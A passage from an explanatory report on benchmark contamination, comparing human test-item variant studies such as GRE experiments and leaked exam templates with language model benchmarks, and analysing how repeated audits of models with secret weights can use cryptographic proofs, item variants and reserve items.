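| 1 cm = 30 km | 4,000 km | 133.3 cm | 130 cm |
| 1 inch = 60 miles | 2,000 miles | 33.3 inches | 30 inches |
| 1 cm = 90 km | 4,000 km | 44.4 cm | 40 cm |

The program calculates the map distance and rounds it down to a multiple of ten to get the second length, so the map distance is always greater and the correct option never changes. A candidate who has heard "for the map question, pick the first option" can get every variant right without doing any maths. In GSM-Symbolic, by contrast, new numbers usually change the answer.

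ETS was also worried about crude rules that work only for one family of questions. Wendler and Bridgeman give the example of adding the two numbers whenever a question mentions jelly beans. ETS's policies at the time assumed that candidates could carry such rules from one variant to another, and the 2004 experiment tested that assumption.

### How the experiment worked

All the students took the same second test, or posttest, which had 27 retired GRE questions. None of them had taken the GRE before. For each posttest question, the researchers prepared three possible questions for the first test, or pretest. The table illustrates them with the baker's problem from the first section.

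| Pretest question | Relation to the posttest question | If the posttest had the baker's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Close variant | Same mathematics; different names, numbers or setting | The potter's mugs |
| Appearance variant | Similar look; different mathematics | The baker who sells only bags of 5 |
| Matched question | Same topic and format; similar difficulty | The choir in rows |

In this report's terms, most close variants are template instances, appearance variants are structural variants, and matched questions play the part of new items.

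The researchers divided the posttest into three sets of nine questions and randomly gave each student one of six pretests, numbered 1 to 6 in the table.

| Posttest questions | Pretests with close variants of them | Pretests with appearance variants | Pretests with matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 1 and 4 | 6 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Set B | 2 and 5 | 4 | 1, 3 and 6 |
| Set C | 3 and 6 | 5 | 1, 2 and 4 |

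This design avoids two problems that make many of the language model studies hard to interpret. Every student answered the same posttest questions, so a difference in difficulty between originals and variants can't explain the results. The comparison group practised on matched questions, so any benefit from general practice cancels out, leaving the extra benefit of having seen a question with the same structure.

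Some conditions made transfer easier than it would be in a real exam. Before the pretest, the students were told that some posttest problems would resemble pretest problems, either visually or mathematically. Before the posttest, some students also saw explanations of the questions they had got wrong. But the students had little reason to study the pretest as carefully as a candidate would study leaked questions.

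### The gain from the same structure

Students who had seen close variants of a set generally did better on it than students who had seen matched questions. Morley and colleagues found the improvement at all ability levels and interpreted it as "some positive transfer".

The summary of the experiment in Wendler and Bridgeman gives no average scores, but it reports that close variants led to better results than matched questions on four of the nine questions in Set A and six of nine in each of the other two sets, or 16 of 27 in total. If close variants made no difference and each question were a coin toss, a count of 16 or more would happen about 22% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of a gain.

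It also suggests that the gain wasn't large. If the six groups were about equal in size, roughly 135 students saw a close variant of any given question and 203 saw a matched one. The difference in accuracy on a single question has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. If close variants had raised accuracy by 5 points on every question, students who saw them should have scored higher on about 22 of the 27 questions. The true gain may have been smaller, or limited to some questions. The count would be more impressive if it included only clear differences, but the summary doesn't specify whether it did.

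### The cost of a misleading resemblance

Appearance variants had a clearer effect. On every set, students did worse after seeing them than after seeing close variants, and generally worse than after seeing matched questions. A student who recognises the baker may start multiplying and subtracting before noticing the bags of five. MATH-Perturb found similar mistakes in language models.

Morley and colleagues also conclude that appearance variants interfered with transfer from the close variants elsewhere in the same test, partly because students with pretests 4 to 6 had lower average scores than those with pretests 1 to 3. But that would happen even without interference, because each of pretests 4 to 6 replaces a set of matched questions with misleading ones. A cleaner analysis would compare students who saw close variants of the same set, with and without appearance variants elsewhere, such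 as those with pretests 1 and 4 for Set A.

The researchers suggest writing item models in pairs, so that the questions from one model look like those from the other but need different mathematics. A candidate who relies on appearance would then often choose the wrong method.

This would discourage shortcuts, but it wouldn't make exposure harmless. If someone had seen only one of the two models, exposure would help them on questions from that model and hurt them on questions from the other. These effects could cancel out in the average score, even though exposure would have changed the result on many questions.

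### Whether variants of one question are equally hard

ETS can give candidates different variants of a question only if the variants are about equally hard. In *Items by Design*, Enright, Morley and Sheehan (1999) created two families of GRE word problems by systematically changing the problems' features, to see how the changes affected difficulty and other statistics. They hoped the results would let ETS try out each new variant on fewer people, but left open how best to manage variants within a large pool of questions.

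Scrams, Mislevy and Sheehan (2002), in *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning Within Antonym and Analogy Variant Families*, found that the variants of vocabulary questions ETS had used in real GRE tests were very similar in difficulty within each family. In a simulation, estimating candidates' ability from what was known about each family, instead of the exact properties of each variant, reduced precision by less than 10%.

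However, candidates can still memorise questions of similar difficulty. ETS removed antonyms and analogies from the GRE in 2011, partly because candidates could prepare for them by memorising.

Bejar and colleagues turned 147 maths questions from a pool of 408 into item models and also found that variants from the same model behaved very similarly. Scores on their experimental test agreed with candidates' real GRE scores about as well as two GRE scores from the same person usually agree. But experienced staff had written out possible variants of each item model and rejected those whose variants seemed to differ more than minimally in difficulty. An item model made from an arbitrary benchmark question may not work as well.

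GRE questions are also less sensitive to arithmetic than many benchmark problems. Wendler and Bridgeman report an experiment in which 13,159 candidates answered questions either with or without an on-screen calculator. On 109 of the 168 questions, the share of correct answers differed by no more than 2 percentage points. Since the calculator made so little difference, moderately larger numbers probably don't make most of these questions much harder for people. But larger numbers can make questions harder for a language model, as Phi-2's results on GSM-Symbolic suggest. Researchers therefore need to check separately whether variants that are equally hard for people are also equally hard for models.

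### Students who practised the leaked templates

The students in the GRE experiment saw one variant of each question, whereas those in *How Much Randomization is Needed to Deter Collaborative Cheating on Asynchronous Exams?* (Chen, West and Zilles, 2018) could practise as many variants as they liked. Their engineering course, which had 425 students, held computer exams over several days, so those who went first could tell the others what to expect. Many exam problems came from templates in the homework system, which produced new numbers for every attempt.

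Chen and colleagues looked for students who practised the exam's templates unusually often after the first student had taken the exam. They flagged a student only if chance would produce such a lopsided choice of practice problems less than once in 10,000 cases. On average, they flagged 5.5% of students per exam.

To estimate what these students gained, Chen and colleagues also used exam problems that had never appeared in the homework. Let $C$ be the flagged students' average score and $N$ the other students' average score. The estimated advantage is

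$$\delta = (C_{\text{homework}} - C_{\text{secret}}) - (N_{\text{homework}} - N_{\text{secret}}),$$

where the subscripts show whether the exam problems came from the homework or had been kept secret. This corrects for the flagged students being slightly weaker in general.

Some exam slots used the same template for every student, while others used one drawn at random from a pool of two or four. The table shows, in percentage points, the flagged students' estimated advantage in exam score and how much larger a share of the relevant templates they had practised than other students had.

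| Templates per exam slot | Score advantage | Extra share of templates practised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 43 |
| 2 | 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 2 | 17 |

When only the numbers changed, test-takers who had seen a variant still had a 13-point advantage. This probably understates the benefit of practising a template, because the other students had the same homework and many would have practised the templates too.

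Larger pools nearly eliminated the advantage, and with four templates it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The figure for pools of two may be too low, because the other students already averaged 89% on those problems, leaving little room to do better. The study is also observational, and students who focus on likely exam problems may differ from their classmates in other ways. Its main result is still consistent with the GRE experiment's finding that people can reuse a method when the numbers change, and suggests that the gain is substantial when they practise deliberately.

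### Look-alikes that reveal foreknowledge

A look-alike question with a different answer can also help identify people who have seen the original. A candidate who answers 67 to the problem about bags of five rolls may have subtracted 5 from 72 because they remembered the old method or because they read the question too quickly. An answer of 22 is much more suspicious, because it was the answer to the original problem, where the baker sold 50 rolls, and the number 50 doesn't appear in the new version.

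In a multiple-choice test, the examiner could include the original question's answer among the wrong options for the variant. Picking that old answer once is little evidence that someone saw the original. With five options, a quarter of wrong guesses would land on it if the wrong options were equally attractive. Someone who guessed wrong on six questions would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of picking the old answer every time. Real options aren't equally attractive, so the examiner would need to know how often people who can't have seen the originals pick the old answers.

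This method misses anyone who knows the original but reads the new question carefully. A broader check compares candidates' results on exposed and unexposed questions. Wang proposes a statistical method for tests with some secure questions, which very few people have seen. If a candidate does much better on the widely used questions than their results on the secure ones would predict, they may have known the widely used questions in advance. GSM1k uses the same idea for language models, with newly written problems as the secure questions.

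### From one variant to thousands

In both the GRE experiment and MATH-Perturb, changing names and numbers left some of the benefit of exposure, while changing the structure removed most or all of it.

The size of the effect in people is a poor guide to its size in models, though. A student who has seen one variant has to notice that another question has the same structure and remember how to solve it. A model's developer can generate thousands of variants from the same template and train the model on them with correct solutions, so the model doesn't have to transfer a method from a single example.

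The success of larger template pools may not carry over to models either. Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to students not knowing every template in a pool, and partly to the difficulty of remembering so many solutions. Going from one template to four would add very little to a model's training data.

Training could also weaken the protection that look-alikes provide. Morley and colleagues expected coaching schools to respond to paired item models by teaching students to tell the two kinds of question apart, which they thought might force the schools to teach the underlying mathematics. A language model trained on both kinds might also learn the mathematics, or it might only learn which small differences in wording call for which of two memorised methods. Testing it on more variants from the same two item models couldn't show which it had learned, but testing it on new items that need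 the same mathematics could.

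## Using variants instead of new items in repeated audits

An auditor who tests a language model every year has the same problem as ETS, because whoever took part in the last round has seen the questions. The problem is worse when the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are a trade secret, because the auditor can't inspect the model or its training data for traces of the old items. Cryptographic proofs let such an auditor trust the reported answers, but they don't make last year's items safe to reuse.

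### What the proof certifies

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe how an owner can prove a test score without revealing the weights:

1. The owner publishes a hash of the weights. This is a short fingerprint that would change if the weights changed, and nobody can work back from it to the weights.
2. The owner runs the model on the test items and produces a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. The proof shows that a model with this hash gave this answer to this input, and reveals nothing else about the weights.
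3. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score. The owner can also prove the score alone and keep the individual answers private.

A customer can later demand a proof for an answer they received, to find out whether the deployed model is the one that passed.

All of this certifies a computation but doesn't show how the owner trained the model or whether the test items were in the training data. South and colleagues concede that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

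*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a more ambitious protocol that also covers training. The owner also commits to the training data and proves that training on it produced the weights. The owner can then compute any function of the data and weights that the auditor asks for, and prove the result. An auditor could ask for a search of the training data for last year's items. But a search for shared strings would miss paraphrases, and the protocol doesn't protect against an owner who manipulates the data itself. The paper demonstrates ZKAudit on image classifiers and small recommender systems, which are tiny compared with a modern language model.

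Proving that a language model gave certain answers has become much more practical. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 250,000 parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 7B and 2.4 seconds to check it. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, a proof covering 1,000 tokens takes about 15 to 24 seconds.

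These figures come from different hardware, and the systems prove somewhat different things. For example, *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights, though it cites another system that does at a similar speed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the layers in its 70-billion-parameter model and reports a single run for that model. Still, if proofs continue to need less compute, the supply of trustworthy test items may soon limit these audits more than the cryptography does.

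### Why commitment protects only the first round

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) recommend that the owner commit to a model first, the auditor then draw the items, and the owner prove the result last. An owner who knows the items beforehand can build a model that passes the audit but does badly on fresh items of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly vulnerable to this.

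In the first round, the published hash prevents the owner from adapting the model to the items. But the owner has to run the model on the items, and so learns them. Before the second round, the owner can train a new model on them and commit to that one. The new commitment is valid, but the old items are no longer independent of the model.

A paraphrase written after the second commitment is a new string, but it isn't independent of the model, because the owner may have trained on its source. Luck and colleagues consider a secure audit unlikely if the auditor reuses items that the owner has largely learned. They didn't study variants, so the auditor must judge from the experiments in earlier sections how much of the old advantage a variant removes.

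Luck and colleagues suggest three ways around the problem. The auditor can gather fresh items every time, but this is the expense that variants are meant to avoid. The auditor can also audit continuously on real users' queries, but then someone has to establish the right answers. Finally, the owner and auditor can use multiparty computation to calculate the answers jointly without either seeing the other's input.

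Multiparty computation would solve the problem most directly, since the owner would never see the items, but it requires a lot of communication. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating, could require transferring 5 petabytes of data and cost $450,000. Answering test questions takes far less computation than training, but language models are far larger than that network.

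### A two-round example

Suppose an audit has 400 items and a pass mark of 70%. A model scores 60% in the first round and fails. The owner trains it on the 400 items without improving the underlying skill, commits to the new weights and returns for a second round.

The exposure advantages in the table are assumptions. The 30 points for reused items come from the invented example in the first section. Paraphrases are given half of that, which is near the middle of the 36% to 64% that carried over in Dekoninck and colleagues' GSM8K experiment. Template instances are given 12 points, or 40% of the advantage for reused items. That is near the bottom of the range for the four models that kept a clear advantage on MATH-Perturb's simple changes, though there was no carry-over in the experiment with much smaller models. The example also assumes that all four sets are equally difficult.

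| Items in round two | Assumed advantage | Expected score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same items | 30 | 90 | nearly 100% |
| Paraphrases | 15 | 75 | 99% |
| Template instances | 12 | 72 | 83% |
| New items | 0 | 60 | under 0.01% |

The model still deserves to fail, but it would very probably pass on either kind of variant.

Other assumptions give other results. Let $u$ be the model's accuracy on the originals without exposure, $e$ its advantage on the originals, $c$ the share of that advantage that carries over, $d$ the difficulty shift and $P$ the pass mark. On average, the model reaches the pass mark when

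$$u - d + c\,e \ge P.$$

With $u = 60$, $e = 30$, $d = 0$ and $P = 70$, this happens when at least a third of the advantage carries over, which is below the whole range measured for paraphrases. If the leak is worth only 12 points, the same model reaches 66% on paraphrases and fails, but a model that would score 65% without exposure reaches 71% and passes. Small leaks therefore mostly affect models close to the pass mark, which are the most important ones to classify correctly in an audit.

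Making the variants harder doesn't solve this. If they are 10 points harder, the exposed model scores 60 − 10 + 15 = 65% and fails. But an unexposed model that would score 75% on the originals also scores 65% and fails, so the auditor can't tell the two apart.

A model that should fail an audit can also pass when the items are new. Spiesberger and colleagues found gains of about 10 points on unseen items of the same kind as those in training. A gain of that size would raise the model in the example to 70% and give it about an even chance of passing an audit with new items.

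### Why many instances are not many items

When an auditor has few templates, drawing many instances from each helps less than it seems to, because a model that solves one instance of a template will probably solve the others.

Let $N$ be the total number of instances, $m$ the number per template and $r$ the correlation between a model's results on two instances of the same template. If $r$ is 0, the results are unrelated, and if it is 1, the model always gets all the instances of a template right or all of them wrong. The correlation multiplies the variance of the average score by $1 + (m-1)r$, so the instances are worth only

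$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent items. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 instances from 100 templates. The table shows what they are worth at different correlations, and the standard error for a model that scores 70%.

| Correlation | Effective number of items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 847 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 318 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 124 | 4.1 |
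| 1 | 100 | 4.6 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even infinitely many instances of a template are worth only two independent items, or $1/r$ in general.

A correlation $r$ of about 0.5 between variants of the same item is realistic. Phi-3-medium averaged 82.5% across the 50 GSM-Symbolic sets, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. At that accuracy, chance variation on 100 unrelated questions would give a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Each set contains one instance of every template, so scores vary between sets only because of differences within templates, which account for a share $1 - r$ of the total variance. The ratio of the two variances is about 0.55, so $r$ is about 0.45. This is a rough estimate from a single model.

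The formula matters when the templates represent a wider range of problems, as they normally do in an audit. If the auditor only wants to know how well a model solves those 100 templates, 5,000 instances give a very precise answer.

Luck and colleagues show how many independent items a strict guarantee can require. In their scheme, a model passes if its observed error rate is at most $\delta$ above the target. A model that meets the target should pass, and one whose true error rate is more than $2\delta$ above the target should fail. They bound the probability of either mistake by $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$, where $n$ is the number of items. With 10,000 items and a $\delta$ of 2 percentage points, the bound is below 0.1%. At a correlation of 0.5, an auditor using template instances would need roughly 5,000 templates for similar precision. The bound is conservative, so a less demanding audit could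 use far fewer items.

Adding more instances also doesn't reduce the advantage from exposure. If the owner has learned to solve the templates, that advantage is the same on 5,000 instances as on 100, and the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

### What new items and checked variants cost

GPQA cost about $268 per question, but more recent figures are much higher. According to Scientific American, mathematicians writing problems for FrontierMath's hardest tier in 2025 were offered $7,500 for each one that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. AI Engineer (2026), which runs a conference for software developers, published a speaker's hypothetical estimate for programming tasks. If each task takes an engineer 60 hours at $250 an hour, it costs $15,000, and a benchmark of 1,000 tasks costs $15 million.

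New items are likely to keep getting more expensive as models improve, because an item that every model solves no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* argues that short, text-only, easily graded questions no longer challenge the best models, and that the alternatives take more time and money to create.

Part of the work of making a new item is checking it, and variants need checking too. Several experts reviewed and tested each GPQA question, and *GPQA* reports that its non-expert validators spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Even careful checking can miss many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them.

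GPQA-style variants could save auditors money. If a language model writes them for free and two people are each paid $50 an hour to spend half an hour checking each one, checking costs roughly $50 per variant. The cost per usable variant is higher because the auditor also pays to check the variants that fail.

| Share of variants that pass | Cost per usable variant | Cost of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $63 | $25,000 |
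| 50% | $100 | $40,000 |
| 12% | $417 | $167,000 |
| New items at GPQA's price | $268 | $107,000 |

Under these assumptions, variants are cheaper than new items if more than about 19% of them pass. The 12% in the table is the share of distracting statements that GPT-5.5 accepted in the GSM-NoOp replication. Simple rewordings should pass much more often, but for auditors who need structural variants, checking could use up much of the saving.

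Variants could save more money on tasks that take days to write. If an engineer could adapt and check an existing programming task in six hours instead of writing a new one in 60, the cost would fall from $15,000 to $1,500. But for complex tasks, it may also be harder to make a variant as difficult as the original, and mistakes in the variant are harder to spot.

### Safeguards for later rounds

The most useful safeguard is a reserve of new items that the owner has never seen. The auditor shows some of them in each round and counts them as seen from then on. A reserve of 2,000 items lasts five rounds at 400 items per round. South and colleagues point out that an auditor can publish the hash of a private test set without revealing its contents. An auditor who does this before the first round can later prove that the items weren't chosen to favour or harm a particular model.

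To make the reserve last longer, the auditor could combine 400 variants with 100 reserve items in each round. In the two-round example, the model would score 75% on paraphrases but 60% on the reserve. A test at the usual 5% level would detect this 15-point difference about 80% of the time. At the prices above, this mixture costs about $52,000 per round, half as much as 400 new items. But if the test finds a difference, the auditor can rely only on the score from the 100 reserve items, which has a standard error of almost 5 points.

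The comparison works only if the variants and reserve items are equally difficult, or if the auditor knows the difficulty shift. Unlike most public benchmarks, a repeated audit has an unexposed model for measuring this, because the owner committed to the first-round model before seeing any items. Once the owner has committed to the second-round model, the auditor can reveal the second-round items and require proven answers from both models. The advantage that exposure gives on variants, over and above any gain on the reserve, is then approximately

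$$(\text{new}_{\text{variants}} - \text{old}_{\text{variants}}) - (\text{new}_{\text{reserve}} - \text{old}_{\text{reserve}}).$$

Suppose the old model scores 58% on the variants and 61% on the reserve, and the new one scores 75% and 63%. The new model gained 17 points on the variants but only 2 on the reserve, so about 15 points of the gain on the variants probably come from exposure. Chen and colleagues used the same correction for students who practised leaked templates. The correction requires the owner to keep the old weights, and with 100 reserve items the estimate is still uncertain by several points.

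The auditor should also calibrate the variants on other companies' models that predate the first round, since the difference in difficulty between the original items and the variants may be unusual for any one model. Models that score near the pass mark are the most informative.

Keeping templates secret helps only until the owner sees an instance and can generate more like it. The auditor should therefore treat a template as exposed once it has produced a test item, and save other templates for later rounds. For each exposed template, the auditor could also keep a secret structural variant that looks similar but needs a different method. The MATH-Perturb results support using such variants, but the variants need careful calibration.

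A model that has improved on the audit's whole format would score higher on the reserve items too, so the auditor also needs a control benchmark with its own unseen items. If the audit score rises by 15 points between rounds and the control score rises by 2, the model has probably learned something specific to the audit's format.

### What developers and evaluators do now

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark, a set of 500 real programming tasks, increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro, which contains different tasks. In the same year, Anthropic continued to report results on SWE-bench Verified but checked for memorised solutions. It also saw some signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, so moving to another public benchmark may help only temporarily.

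Anthropic used a language model to compare each of its model's solutions with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. Removing tasks with a probability above 0.7 excluded 8% to 15% of each of three SWE-bench benchmarks and narrowed Claude Mythos Preview's lead over an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by at most 3.5 points. This is fairly good evidence that copied solutions don't explain the lead. But the filter would probably miss cases where a model reuses a method it learned from a task without reproducing the reference code.

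The same system card shows that variants are more practical for some benchmarks than others. Anthropic's staff could rewrite chart questions from CharXiv, but in MMMU-Pro, another benchmark with images, they found only a limited number of questions that could easily be changed without affecting their difficulty. Those questions weren't representative of the whole benchmark, so Anthropic left out the MMMU-Pro results.

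Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training data ended, so neither the problems nor paraphrases of them could have been in that data. Competitions like this are an independent source of new items, but an olympiad has only six problems a year and covers a narrow range of skills.

Contributors to FrontierMath's hardest tier had to sign nondisclosure agreements and discuss the problems only on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in case their emails were scanned by a language model and later used to train it. These precautions protect the problems before a test, but they can't keep them secret from a model's owner who receives them during the test.

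None of these examples is a repeated audit of a model with secret weights. Anthropic, for instance, could search its own training data, which an outside auditor usually can't do. Even with that access, it used the rewritten chart questions to check the original score and didn't permanently replace the benchmark with them.
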